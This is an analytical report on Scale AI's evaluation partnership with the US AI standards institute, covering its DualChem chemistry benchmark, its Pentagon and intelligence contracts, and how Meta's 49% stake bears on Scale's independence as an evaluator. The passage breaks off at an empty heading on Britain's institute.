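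If the institute has a full copy of the questions and the right to use them, it can test unreleased models without Scale or ask another firm to test them. If Scale has sole control, anyone who wants a DualChem score has to go through Scale. That control could also give Scale an advantage over rivals, which could sign their own agreements with the institute but would have to write and check hundreds of new questions to offer a comparable test.

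Keeping the questions secret is difficult. Scale can run a model with downloadable weights on its own machines, but it has to send the questions to the developer's servers to test a model that runs only there. Testing dozens of models this way could expose the questions to several companies, unless they agree not to keep the questions or train on them. Scale also sells training data, so it has to keep the questions away from the staff who produce that data. Sehwag's post does not describe precautions against either risk.

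Another evaluator might be able to use DualChem without seeing its questions. NIST is already working with OpenMined on methods for confidential evaluation. Executive Gov reports that these are meant partly for cases where intellectual property or national security prevents people from sharing a benchmark. Scale could keep the questions on a protected system, let the second evaluator connect a model to it and release only the scores. Nobody appears to have announced such a plan for DualChem.

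That would let a second evaluator repeat Scale's measurements, but not check the answer key. If 5% of the reference answers were wrong, a model could lose up to 30 marks for correct answers, enough to reverse the ranking of two models with close scores. Outside chemists would need to read at least a sample of the questions to find such errors. Publishing the whole test would let more people check it, but would also make it easier for developers to train models on it. NIST treats the effect of publishing benchmarks on later testing as an open question.

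### DualChem and the promises of 2025

Chemistry is a better use of the partnership than the mathematics, reasoning and coding Scale suggested in 2025. Developers can write coding tests without government help, but government specialists know things about chemical threats that developers may not.

Scale has done less to deliver the service it promised developers. In her post, Sehwag presents the work mainly as a way to help policymakers and government buyers. She does not explain how a small company could get its model tested on DualChem or mention sharing results with institutes abroad.

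Neither partner has publicly explained why their first joint test took so long. A lack of skill at Scale is unlikely to be the reason. In February 2026, eight months before DualChem, the company and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, published a biology study that covered eight sets of tasks and had a control group. The agency's change of name and priorities may have slowed the chemistry project, or the experts may have needed a long time to write and check 600 questions.

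## Scale's other evaluation and government work

Scale's government business grew quickly during the twenty months before DualChem came out. In September 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $100 million, and in May 2026 it raised the limit to $500 million. Scale was already building prototypes for the Pentagon in 2023, and little of the later work seems to be testing, so this growth may not have resulted from the institute's choice of Scale as an evaluator.

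### The record before February 2025

Scale AI's *Responsible AI with Scale Evaluation for the Public Sector* (2024), a post for government buyers, lists among the company's credentials a red-teaming platform that Scale contributed to an event at DEF CON 31, a 2023 hacker conference, with support from the White House. This is decent evidence that Scale could host a public exercise, but weaker evidence that it could write a good test.

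The post also lists WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. The Code World Model and Beam reports later included their own models' results on WMDP's chemistry questions, which is better evidence of the test's value than Scale's description. Humanity's Last Exam came out shortly before Scale's agreement with the institute. Scale made both benchmarks with the Center for AI Safety, so if benchmarks had been the institute's only reason for choosing Scale, that nonprofit would have been about as good a choice. Fenkell said Scale had the capacity as well as the skill, which better explains the decision.

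The closest precedent for DualChem was a one-year contract that Scale got in February 2024 from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon's path for testing and evaluating large language models* (2024) describes the plan. Department staff would help write prompts and reference answers, and several layers of reviewers would check that each answer was as good as expected from a human in the military. Scale would hold these pairs back, run existing models on them and summarise the results in short model cards. Officials wanted models to eventually alert them when a task fell outside the subjects tested. The first part of this plan looks a lot like DualChem, with military staff in place of chemists.

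Demarest (2024) noted that the announcement gave no dollar value, and neither he nor DefenseScoop reported whether other firms had competed. In its release, Scale AI said it would integrate the benchmarks into its own testing platform. The Pentagon may also have received copies, but if the tests ran only on Scale's platform, another firm would have had trouble taking over when the year was up.

Scale immediately used the contract to advertise to potential customers. In the same release, it presented the Pentagon's adoption of its testing method as a sign of its commitment to safe AI, and by June it was naming the CDAO alongside OpenAI as a customer.

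### Ceilings and actual spending

Demarest also wrote that Scale had won a contract of nearly $250 million in 2022. That figure was the most that agencies could order from Scale and 78 other vendors combined.

The arrangement was a blanket purchase agreement, under which an agency settles terms with suppliers in advance and places orders later if it needs anything. The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which later became part of the CDAO, wanted it for buying AI tests. Scale AI (2022) announced its selection as a "government-wide AI partner" under a $249 million ceiling. This was accurate, but readers could easily miss that the ceiling covered all 79 vendors. An equal split would have given each vendor about $3.2 million, though JAIC said each award could be worth up to $15 million.

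HigherGov's *W52P1J22A0073*, the entry for Scale's agreement in a commercial contract database, shows 0% of the $249 million ceiling used. Scale may still have earned something, because rounding could hide about $1.2 million in orders and the database may have missed some, but it almost certainly did not earn the full amount.

Small businesses made up 44 of the 79 selected vendors, according to GovConWire's *JAIC Announces Selection of 79 Vendors for AI Test & Evaluation BPA* (2022). But a place on the list is worth little to a firm of any size if agencies rarely order from it.

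### The Pentagon agreement of 2025

The Pentagon has made much more use of its 2025 agreement with Scale. This is a production "other transaction" agreement, which avoids many of the usual procurement rules. *From Prototype to Production* (Harris, 2025), a post on Scale's blog, gives its terms as five years and a $100 million ceiling. The Pentagon committed $40.7 million to the first project, for AI-ready data, according to Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon* (2025).

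When the ceiling rose in May 2026, Scale said demand had exceeded the original limit, according to Washington Technology's *DOD grows Scale AI agreement to $500M* (2026). Dan Tadross, who runs the company's public sector business, said in Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) that the Pentagon had been "pushing the limits" of the first deal. Neither article gives the total value of the orders. The only commitment with a public figure is the $40.7 million, about 8% of the new ceiling. The department has presumably ordered more, since it would not otherwise have needed to raise the limit.

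Most of what the Pentagon can order from Scale is not testing. *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (Harris, 2026) lists labelled satellite and radar images, a platform for building, testing and running AI on classified networks, a decision-making tool for intelligence and military staff, and short engineering projects.

Nobody has said publicly whether other firms competed for the 2025 agreement. Federal law lets the Defense Department turn a successful prototype into a production deal without a second competition if firms competed for the prototype. Harris traced the agreement to two and a half years of prototypes for the CDAO, so the department probably awarded it this way.

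The terms for placing orders are a bigger problem for a rival than the ceiling. Any part of the department can order any Scale product or service without a new competition, and the CDAO pays part of the bill. The CDAO's share is not public, but suppose it is 20%. If Scale and a startup each offered to test a model for an Army office for $1 million, the office would pay $800,000 for Scale's work and the full $1 million for the startup's. The startup would have to cut its price by a fifth to cost the office the same, and the office would still have to find a contract to buy its work under.

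### Korea and the purchasing schedule

Two later arrangements are closer to Scale's work with the US institute. On 28 October 2025, Scale signed a memorandum of understanding with Korea's AI Safety Institute. Scale AI (2025) described plans for joint research, new benchmarks, red teaming and advice on implementing Korea's main AI law. The announcement did not give a value for the agreement or mention any competition for it.

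In May 2026, Scale AI and Carahsoft (2026) announced that Scale's testing services and AI platform were available through Carahsoft's schedule with the General Services Administration. A schedule is a contract that works like a catalogue with prices agreed in advance, and Carahsoft is a reseller that holds many such contracts. The listing lets agencies buy Scale's tests more quickly but does not require them to, and the companies announced no orders.

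| Date | Arrangement | Legal form | Value | Competition | Testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | JAIC testing services | Blanket purchase agreement | $249 million ceiling, shared | Yes, with 79 winners | Yes |
| February 2024 | CDAO tests for language models | One-year contract | Not announced | Not stated | Yes |
| September 2025, enlarged May 2026 | CDAO data and software | Production other transaction agreement | Ceiling of $100 million, then $500 million; one known commitment of $40.7 million | Not stated; new orders need none | A small part |
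| October 2025 | Korea's AI Safety Institute | Memorandum of understanding | None stated | Not stated | Yes, with other research |
| May 2026 | Carahsoft listing | Reseller's purchasing schedule | None; no orders announced | Not stated | Yes, with software |

### Whether the institute's choice led to later work

Scale has not said that the institute's choice helped it win any of this work. In its posts about the Pentagon agreement, Scale credits the earlier prototypes and demand from the armed services. It described the Korean memorandum as the continuation of a "long-standing partnership", and the Carahsoft release cites two White House budget office memoranda on adopting AI and buying it faster. None of these documents mentions the institute.

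This omission does not prove much. Agencies often don't publish their reasons for choosing a supplier, and a salesperson can mention the institute in a meeting without leaving a public record. Scale may also have had a reason to play the connection down. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Vice President Vance had told world leaders in Paris that the US was focused on "AI opportunity" over "AI safety", so an endorsement from an AI Safety Institute may not have helped much in selling to the Pentagon that year. Still, Scale had told government buyers about its place in the institute's consortium in 2024, so I would expect at least one of the later announcements to mention a much closer tie if it had mattered to the sale.

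The kind of work that followed is better evidence, because an endorsement of Scale's testing should have helped it sell tests before it helped sell labelled satellite images. Yet the only public commitment is for data, and the later testing arrangements have no stated value. The timing also points to other causes. The Pentagon prototypes began around March 2023, almost two years before the agreement with the institute. In early March 2025, only about three weeks after the agreement, news came that Scale would take part in Thunderforge, a Pentagon programme of AI tools for military planners. Officials had probably chosen Scale before the agreement.

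The Korean memorandum is the most likely exception. Korea belonged to the network of institutes that Scale had offered to share test results with, and the memorandum covers similar work. Korean officials could reasonably have found the American example somewhat reassuring. But Scale said that it and the Korean side were already collaborating, and did not say when they had started.

Scale's existing contracts explain the Pentagon agreement better than the institute's selection of Scale does. Its security arrangements must also have helped, since it offers its products on networks up to Top Secret. Scale's size is a less convincing explanation, because it lost an even larger contract to a smaller company the same month.

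### The contract Scale lost

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite imagery for the military and intelligence services. On 25 September 2025, eight days after Scale announced its Pentagon agreement, NGA chose Enabled Intelligence over Scale for Sequoia, a seven-year data-labelling contract worth up to $708 million. Scale was the incumbent, already labelling images for NGA's Maven programme. Enabled Intelligence was founded in 2020, according to Bloomberg's *Scale AI Loses to Smaller Startup in Bid for US Intel Work* (2025).

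Scale sued, and the Court of Federal Claims' *Scale AI, Inc. v. United States* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of how an agency chose between a large AI company and a small one. NGA rated Scale's bid unacceptable because of its quality control. Scale would let some of its labellers work at 70–75% accuracy and have experienced reviewers correct the results, with an internal target of 95%. To reach that target from 70%, the reviewers would have to fix at least 25 of the 30 wrong labels in every 100 without adding new errors. Enabled Intelligence proposed 95% accuracy from the start, followed by a full review.

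NGA also objected to how Scale proposed to audit finished labels. The auditor would take the area where the box drawn around an object overlaps the object's true position and divide it by the total area the two cover. Scale would count the label as correct if the result was at least 20%. For a square object 10 metres wide, a box of the same size could be 6.7 metres too far to one side and still pass. Under the 50% threshold of a public satellite dataset that NGA used for comparison, it could be off by only 3.3 metres. The objection is awkward for a company that sells measurement, although labelling images and testing chatbots are different jobs.

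NGA found three of the four finalists' written bids unacceptable, but the contracting officer invited only Scale to revise its proposal alongside Enabled Intelligence. Scale failed to fix the problem, and the court upheld the award in July 2026.

The institute's selection of Scale could hardly have helped the company here. NGA judged bidders on a demonstration, technical approach, past performance, security, intellectual property and price. Scale could perhaps have cited its agreement with the institute as past performance, but NGA wanted past contracts for work similar to Sequoia, and writing chemistry questions is not very similar to labelling satellite images.

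### What a small firm has to pay for first

Enabled Intelligence won, but competing for federal work is still expensive for a startup. NGA issued its request for proposals in September 2024 and took a year to choose a winner. In that time a bidder had to prepare a 45-minute demonstration, written proposals, software licences and detailed prices, then answer questions and revise its bid. The lawsuit kept the award in doubt for several more months. A startup has to pay its staff throughout, without knowing whether it will earn anything.

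Companies must also pay for security before they earn revenue. Bidders for Sequoia had to supply a certificate about foreign interests in the company, and Scale was the only finalist that failed the security requirement at first. Work on classified networks also requires cleared staff and approved systems. A small firm cannot spend much less on these than a large one, because a secure room costs about the same for a $1 million contract as for a $50 million one.

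NGA also rated bidders on their past work and allowed up to five references. A firm with no relevant history got a neutral rating, but could still lose to a rival with a strong record. Enabled Intelligence got the highest rating with the help of references from BAE Systems, a large defence contractor on its team. The judge thought Scale might be right that NGA should not have counted those references, but found that Scale had not shown that excluding them would have changed the outcome. A subcontractor's references counted only if it was to perform at least 25% of the work by price, so a small firm had to give up at least a quarter of the contract to use them.

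Larger companies can cover these costs more easily. A hypothetical testing startup that spends $1 million a year on clearances, secure systems and bid writers, and keeps 20% of its federal revenue after other costs, would need $5 million a year in federal work to break even. An equal share of the 2022 testing agreement would have brought in about $630,000 a year over five years, leaving about $126,000 towards the $1 million. If Scale had the same costs and received $20 million a year under its original Pentagon ceiling, the $1 million would be 5% of that revenue.

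A small firm can avoid some of this by working under a larger one. CalypsoAI, an AI-testing company, joined the 2022 agreement as a teammate of the contractor Noblis, according to Noblis' *JAIC Factsheet* (2023). A reseller such as Carahsoft can also add a startup's product to a schedule the reseller already holds. In both cases the startup depends on another company to reach buyers and presumably gives up some of the revenue.

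The institute's agreement with Scale was a CRADA, which did not require most of this preparation, but a firm that had already done it could benefit more from the institute's approval. If the institute had signed the same agreement with a 20-person startup, an Army office that liked the startup's tests would still have needed a contract to buy them. From September 2025, the same office could order tests from Scale by sending money to the Pentagon's central contracting authority.

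## Meta's investment and the evaluator's independence

Scale called itself independent in the title of its February 2025 announcement, *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. But most of its revenue came from the kind of companies whose models it offered to test. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025), Google spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, roughly 17% of Scale's revenue.

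A company in this position has a reason not to annoy a large customer with a bad score. It also has a reason to find faults, because a developer whose model does poorly in chemistry may want to buy chemistry examples to train it on. If Scale had already sold that developer such examples, it would be partly grading its own product. All of these incentives existed four months before Meta bought its stake, and because they conflict, it is hard to say whether a biased Scale would have graded too leniently or too harshly.

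### What Meta bought

In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale for 49% of the company and hired its chief executive (O'Brien, 2025, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*). The deal valued Scale at about $29 billion, roughly double its valuation a year earlier. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) described the stake as non-voting, which normally means that Meta cannot use its shares to elect directors. Meta's stake would still lose about $490 million in value if Scale's value fell by $1 billion.

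Meta's investment gives it a share in Scale's gains and losses but gives Scale no share in Meta's, so a flattering score for a Meta model would not by itself earn Scale anything. Scale would gain only if Meta rewarded it, most obviously with more data contracts. Meta was in a good position to do that, since it said when the deal closed that the two companies would deepen their work on producing data.

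Alexandr Wang became Meta's chief AI officer and head of its new Superintelligence Labs, according to The Decoder's *Meta founds Superintelligence Labs with top acquisitions from OpenAI and Google*. He kept a seat on Scale's board. Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer, took over as interim chief executive. Axios reported that few of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees were expected to follow Wang.

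Several of Meta's rivals reacted within days. Five unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, which had planned to pay Scale about $200 million in 2025, now planned to cut ties. Microsoft was also pulling back, and xAI was looking to end its work with Scale. Customers often gave Scale proprietary data and prototype products to work on, and the sources said rivals were afraid of exposing their research plans to Meta.

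OpenAI's departure is weak evidence that customers feared Meta. Just after the deal, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said OpenAI intended to keep working with Scale. Days later, a spokesperson confirmed that the work was ending (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). The spokesperson said OpenAI had already been winding it down before Meta invested, because it needed more specialised expertise than Scale could provide. Reuters' sources also dated the decision to several months earlier. Google is a better example because sources said the deal led it to try to move all its key contracts, although it too had been looking for other suppliers for more than a year.

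Jonathan Siddharth, who runs the data company Turing, told Reuters that leading AI labs now saw neutrality as essential. The head of Handshake said demand had tripled overnight. Both companies compete with Scale and had a commercial interest in making these claims.

These departures probably made Scale more dependent on Meta. Suppose Google and Meta had each accounted for $150 million of Scale's $870 million in revenue. Google's departure would raise Meta's share from 17% to 21%, even if Meta spent no more. Scale's growing Pentagon business would reduce that dependence. The company has since claimed on its home page, *Reliable AI Systems for Critical Decisions*, that it powers 90% of the world's leading generative AI model builders. It did not say whether that figure includes former customers, and Meta is the only large chatbot developer in its customer examples.

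### SEAL after the deal

Summer Yue, who had led SEAL from its launch and spoke for Scale in the February announcement, also went to Meta. TBPN Digest's *Meta's Super Intelligence Lab talent surge* (2025) reported on 8 July that she had joined Wang there to work on safety and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). Other researchers also left. In two papers from the following winter, Scale noted that three of the authors had done the work while at the company, but did not say where they had gone.

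The lab continued without them. Now called Scale Labs, it lists eleven evaluation papers from between early November 2025 and late February 2026 on its *Papers* page. One, on biological risks, is close to the institute's interests. The lab was still publishing in September 2026, according to its *Research to Advance AI* page, although most of its work that summer seems to have been about how well AI agents do professional jobs. DualChem followed in October.

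Scale evidently kept enough people to build tests, but the person who had presented the lab to the public as a judge of other companies' models left for one of those companies.

### Scale's assurances and the institute's silence

On 18 June, Scale promised its customers that Meta would get no access to Scale's internal systems or to customers' confidential information (Lennon and Levinson, *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, 2025). It said Wang would have no part in daily management and would remain bound to keep Scale's secrets. Scale's rules also provided for directors to step aside from matters involving a conflict of interest. Two weeks later, Droege said Meta, a customer since 2019, had "no preferential access", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025).

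These promises are sensible for a data supplier but less useful for a tester, because none of them concerns how Scale scores a model. Lennon and Levinson did not mention SEAL or the agreement with the institute, and a developer that only wanted a test might wonder whether it counted as a customer. They also cited outside security certifications such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, but an auditor for one of these could find every server secure without learning whether a Meta model had been allowed to retake a test that its rivals took once.

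Scale would also enforce most of the promises itself. Wang's recusal, for example, depends on somebody at Scale noticing that a board discussion involves a competitor of Meta. He ran the company until June 2025, so he presumably left with a good idea of what its largest customers were buying, and recusal cannot remove that knowledge.

The institute does not appear to have commented on the deal or announced a review of its agreement with Scale. Its name and priorities changed that same month, which may have left officials little time for the matter. The agreement remained in place, and in October 2026 Scale told FedScoop that it was still in discussions with the institute. Neither FedScoop's article nor Scale's post about DualChem mentions Meta's stake.

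A developer deciding in July 2025 whether to send Scale an unreleased model had no public statement from the government to rely on. Officials may have questioned Scale in private, and the unpublished research plan may already have included rules about conflicts of interest.

### Lenient scoring

A tester can favour a model while marking every answer correctly. If a model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and Scale ran each rival's model once but reported the best of three runs for Meta's, the Meta model would gain about 1.7 points on average. Giving Meta's model better instructions or tools could add more. An outsider who checked the marking would find nothing wrong, because all the published answers would be real.

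Ownership could also affect which tests an evaluator writes. The UK's AI Security Institute says an evaluator's legitimacy depends partly on freedom from conflicts "in choosing which risks to evaluate for." Meta has released models whose weights anyone can download. A test of how easily users can remove the safeguards from such models would be more awkward for Meta than for a developer that keeps its weights private. An evaluator that wanted to please Meta could propose testing something else.

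The best safeguard against giving one model extra help is a written procedure, fixed before testing starts, that gives every model the same tools and number of attempts. If people mark the answers, Scale can hide which model wrote them. A second tester can then repeat some of the runs. The safeguard for the choice of subject is to let someone other than Scale make it, as the government did when it picked chemistry for DualChem.

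Scale's managers have good reasons not to cheat, since a rigged result could ruin the lab's reputation and endanger its government business, and Meta would bear 49% of the loss in Scale's value. But outsiders who cannot see the procedure have to take Scale's honesty on trust, so the concern about independence does not depend on assuming that Scale would cheat.

### Leaks in two directions

A developer that submits an unreleased model to Scale has to worry about what Meta might learn. If Scale queries the model over the internet, it never handles the weights, so a leak from the test would not let Meta copy the model. But Meta could still learn the model's weaknesses. The test date could also be useful to Meta, because a company that books pre-deployment testing is probably planning a release soon afterwards.

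Scale's confidentiality promises mostly address this worry, if they cover testing. Separate storage for each developer, a short list of staff with access, and a log of who opened what would help. Having an outside auditor check the log would help more than another promise from Scale, because developers could not otherwise tell whether the rules had worked.

Information could also leak from the test to Meta's developers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that most research on access has focused on protecting developers and neglected the privacy of evaluators. It also argues that without that privacy, people may have trouble trusting an evaluator's independence or results. This is especially relevant to Scale, whose former chief executive and head of research both work for Meta.

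For example, suppose Meta obtained 60 of the 600 questions in a test like DualChem and trained a model on them. If the model would otherwise have got half of those 60 right and now gets them all, it gains 30 correct answers, enough to raise a score of 50% to 55%. That gain is larger than the 4-point margin of error for a score of 50%. Nothing suggests this has happened, and DualChem came out more than a year after Yue left. A tester can guard against it by keeping some questions in reserve. If a model does much better on the old questions than on equally difficult new ones, it has probably seen the old ones.

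### Rivals that stay away

Developers can avoid a tester they distrust even if the tester does nothing wrong. *Ensuring mutual privacy* points out that many are already hesitant to give outsiders deep access to their models. The reaction of Scale's data customers shows that some were unwilling to risk Meta learning their plans, even though they were buying something they needed. A developer that volunteered for testing would take a similar risk in return for a second opinion.

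Nobody knows whether Scale lost any testing this way. No developer has publicly refused a test because of Meta, but none is known to have used the service, so there is no earlier demand to compare with.

Developers' refusals to work with Scale would matter most before a model's release, because Scale could run DualChem on publicly available models without their cooperation. The largest developers could take unreleased models directly to the institute. Small developers had fewer alternatives, though many of them would have been of less interest to Meta.

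The remedy is to give developers a choice of tester. If a second firm could run the same tests, a company that distrusted Meta could go there instead, and the institute would still get comparable results. The law allowed the institute to arrange this. Better confidentiality rules at Scale might persuade some developers to return, but they may not satisfy a company that does not want its closest competitor's affiliate to see its model.

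### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of a dozen organisations that test AI models or work on related policy. On 18 September 2026 it published an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. More than 100 people had signed it at publication, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and Transluce's *Governance* later put the number above 200. (Transluce is a nonprofit that founded and chairs the Forum.)

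The letter came fifteen months after Meta's investment, concerned a different kind of testing and did not bind Scale, so Scale did not violate it. The letter is still a useful comparison because the signatories had to decide which ties to a developer would make an evaluator's findings hard to believe.

| Minimum condition | Scale's situation | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| No ownership by a frontier AI company | Meta holds 49%, without voting rights | No, on an ordinary reading |
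| No governance by a frontier AI company | Meta's chief AI officer is a director | Doubtful |
| No other significant business with frontier AI companies | Scale sells training data to Meta and other developers | No |
| No payment or reward that depends on the findings | No such payment is known; Scale published no prices | Unknown |

Meta's stake in Scale seems to conflict with the purpose of the Forum's ownership condition, which is to keep an evaluator free of a developer's financial interests. The stake is worth $14.3 billion, and at 49% it seems about as likely to compromise a tester as a 51% stake would be. Scale's defenders could still argue that the company meets the condition as written, because the Forum did not set a percentage and Meta's shares carry no votes, so Meta does not control Scale in the usual legal sense.

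Governance is harder to judge. Wang is one director, and Scale has not said that he represents Meta on the board. He might have kept his seat because he founded Scale. But he also runs Meta's AI work, so Google may not be reassured even if he doesn't formally represent Meta. The forum post *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* proposes a simpler rule, that AI companies should hold no board seats at evaluators. Scale could quickly satisfy this rule by replacing Wang with someone who doesn't work for an AI developer.

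Scale would find the condition on other business much harder to meet, and it would have failed in February 2025 too. Even if Meta sold all its shares, Scale would still be selling data to companies whose models it tests. Only separating the testing lab from the data business would clearly solve this problem. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier companies pay for assessments through a common fund, so that no evaluator depends on the company it assesses for its fee. That would help a lab whose only income is from testing, but a developer could still show its displeasure with Scale by cancelling a data contract.

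A data contract could even breach the Forum's condition on payment, which covers any "other reward" that depends on the findings. A developer could reward a favourable report by buying more data from Scale, without putting a bonus for good scores into the testing contract. There is no evidence that this happened, but it would be very hard to detect, because Scale's customers have ordinary reasons to buy data.

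Scale might do better under the Forum's longer standard, AEF-1, published in December 2025. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that AEF-1 forbids a company from controlling the evaluator that tests its system, but doesn't forbid a competitor from controlling that evaluator. Scale could therefore test a Google model under AEF-1 if it disclosed Meta's stake. If it tested a Meta model, the question would be whether Meta exercised "organizational or financial control", and Scale could point to Meta's lack of votes. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with American heart associations' rules for medical guidelines, under which a panel member with a tie to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations affected.

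In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman also argues that the Forum's members are closely tied to the AI industry through their funders and the careers of their staff. Some members could also gain from the letter, because a rule against selling training data would remove a large competitor and be easy for a nonprofit that only tests models to follow. This is a good reason not to treat the Forum as a neutral judge, but the conditions are fairly well justified without its authority, since most people would want to know if an evaluator was nearly half owned by a company whose models it tested.

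NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that outside evaluators had no uniform set of rules and faced potential conflicts of interest and a lopsided relationship with AI companies.

### Does writing a benchmark require less independence?

Scale's best defence is that DualChem is a benchmark for the government, not a verdict on any one company. Writing an exam usually requires less independence than deciding whether a particular student passes. Officials helped shape DualChem, every model got the same questions, and Scale left the policy decisions to the government. AI companies also have technical knowledge that governments need, so barring anyone with ties to them would exclude many of the people best able to write a test.

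This defence is partly right, but whoever writes a test can influence which model comes top by choosing how many questions to ask on each topic. Suppose Meta's model answers 70% of questions on synthesis correctly and 50% of those on managing information, while a rival's model does the reverse. On a test with 400 synthesis questions and 200 on information, Meta's model scores 63% and the rival's 57%. If the test writer swaps those numbers of questions, the scores swap too, even with the same answer key. Government advice on DualChem's categories reduces this risk, and having officials set the number of questions in each category would reduce it further.

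Besides writing tests, Scale offered to run them for developers, which is why it called itself an evaluator, and it also ran DualChem. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, warned of bias where "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Scale is closer to that position than an outside evaluator should be, though Meta owns only part of it and most of the models it tests belong to others.

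Writing the test questions and running the tests can be separated fairly easily. Scale could keep writing questions with government scientists, while the institute or another firm ran the models and published the scores. Scale's ties to Meta would then matter much less, since government scientists could check the questions for favouritism and Scale would not run the tests. Keeping both jobs at Scale is more convenient, but the defence of its independence then depends on a distinction between the jobs that Scale does not maintain in practice.

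Disclosure would take even less effort. In her post about DualChem, Sehwag recommended "independent assessments" to policymakers and government buyers. One sentence about Meta's 49% stake in Scale would have let those readers judge how independent this assessment was.

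## The other partners in federal AI testing

Scale's position was not exclusive, because the institute worked with many other organisations and could have offered any of them a similar agreement. But nobody has publicly identified another private company that wrote tests with the institute and offered to run them on other firms' models. Scale's position became less important in June 2026, when President Trump's executive order gave the leading role in testing models for hacking ability to the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic surveillance and code-breaking.

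### Direct agreements with the largest developers

The institute's August 2024 memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic covered access to new models and joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. NIST said at the time that the institute would work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that the government had renegotiated the older partnerships to reflect Commerce Secretary Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson confirmed that the arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda.

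The 2026 agreements allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from across government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists whom the institute convenes from several agencies. A private evaluator could join the classified testing only if it had cleared staff and approved systems, which Scale has but most startups do not.

Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counted all five major American frontier labs as participants. The five do not include Meta, which owns part of Scale. Meta attended a White House meeting in August about carrying out the June order, so its absence from the list does not mean it refused government testing.

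By May the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month if the work began with the first memoranda. If it had received its current $10 million a year throughout and spent it all on those evaluations, each would have cost at most about $400,000 on average. The actual cost must be lower, because the institute also writes guidance and runs research projects.

The largest developers could go straight to the institute, so Scale was left with the smaller developers it had promised to serve in 2025 and with writing tests for the government. The test-writing part of the partnership produced DualChem.

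### The consortium and the smaller partners

NIST's consortium of about 280 members is much easier to join, since it accepts qualified applicants in the order they apply. Existing members did not have to reapply when NIST reopened the consortium to applicants in May 2026, but NIST said it would ask them to sign an amendment accepting the group's new scope.

The members now divide their work among six task groups, which FedScoop listed as testing and evaluation, risks and impacts, the science of measurement, the bias and limits of generative tools, documentation, and chemical and biological security. A small testing firm could contribute to several of these. A containment startup would have more trouble finding a suitable group, since none is named for keeping a running system within its limits, although testing and evaluation could include checking whether such controls work.

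Consortium membership lets a small firm meet government scientists, which seems to be how Scale's own agreement began, but it does not give the firm a joint product with its name on it. Because NIST has published no record of the consortium's work, a startup that contributed a good idea would struggle to prove it to a customer.

OpenMined is the best-documented small partner, and its CRADA shows that small organisations can be selected. But OpenMined does not offer a testing service like Scale's, so its selection is weak evidence of whether officials would sign up a second general evaluator. Small companies that sell security testing or isolation software are harder to find in the institute's announcements, and any work they do through the consortium is not public.

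### A $10 million agency

The institute had serious problems of its own by the time DualChem came out. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what Britain spends on its counterpart, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job in April after four days, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months.

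The institute had also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, so people could no longer read what government testers had found in new models. In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The institute continued some public work, and in late November it invited comments on NIST's draft guidance for measuring uplift.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared that political appointees would soften findings to suit the industry. Others thought a closer connection to the president might bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

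The lack of money affects which partners an agency can have. Suppose the institute employs 30 people at $250,000 each, including overheads. That takes $7.5 million, leaving $2.5 million for everything else. If a good test costs $1 million to write, the institute can pay for two a year. If an outside partner pays instead, the institute has to supply only its existing staff's time, and those 30 people might be able to advise on five or six tests.

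Scale could afford this sort of arrangement. A $1 million test would have cost it about 0.1% of its 2024 revenue. A startup that had raised $3 million from investors would spend a third of that money on a test the government would not pay for. The startup might write a better test, but it would still be the less practical partner, even if nobody at the institute favoured large firms.

The ban on paying a partner under a CRADA makes the problem worse but doesn't fully explain it. A richer institute could buy a test from the startup through an ordinary contract, with advertised terms and competing bids. Ten $1 million tests would take an eighth of an $80 million annual budget, which is roughly the British figure, but all of a $10 million one.

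Partners that fund their own work also have more influence over what gets built. They can decline a subject that has no commercial use, or keep control of the finished questions. The government chose the subject of DualChem, so Scale did not set all the terms. But Scale ran the test and published the results while the institute was not publishing model reports of its own, so the partnership's findings available that autumn carried Scale's name.

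### Britain's larger institute

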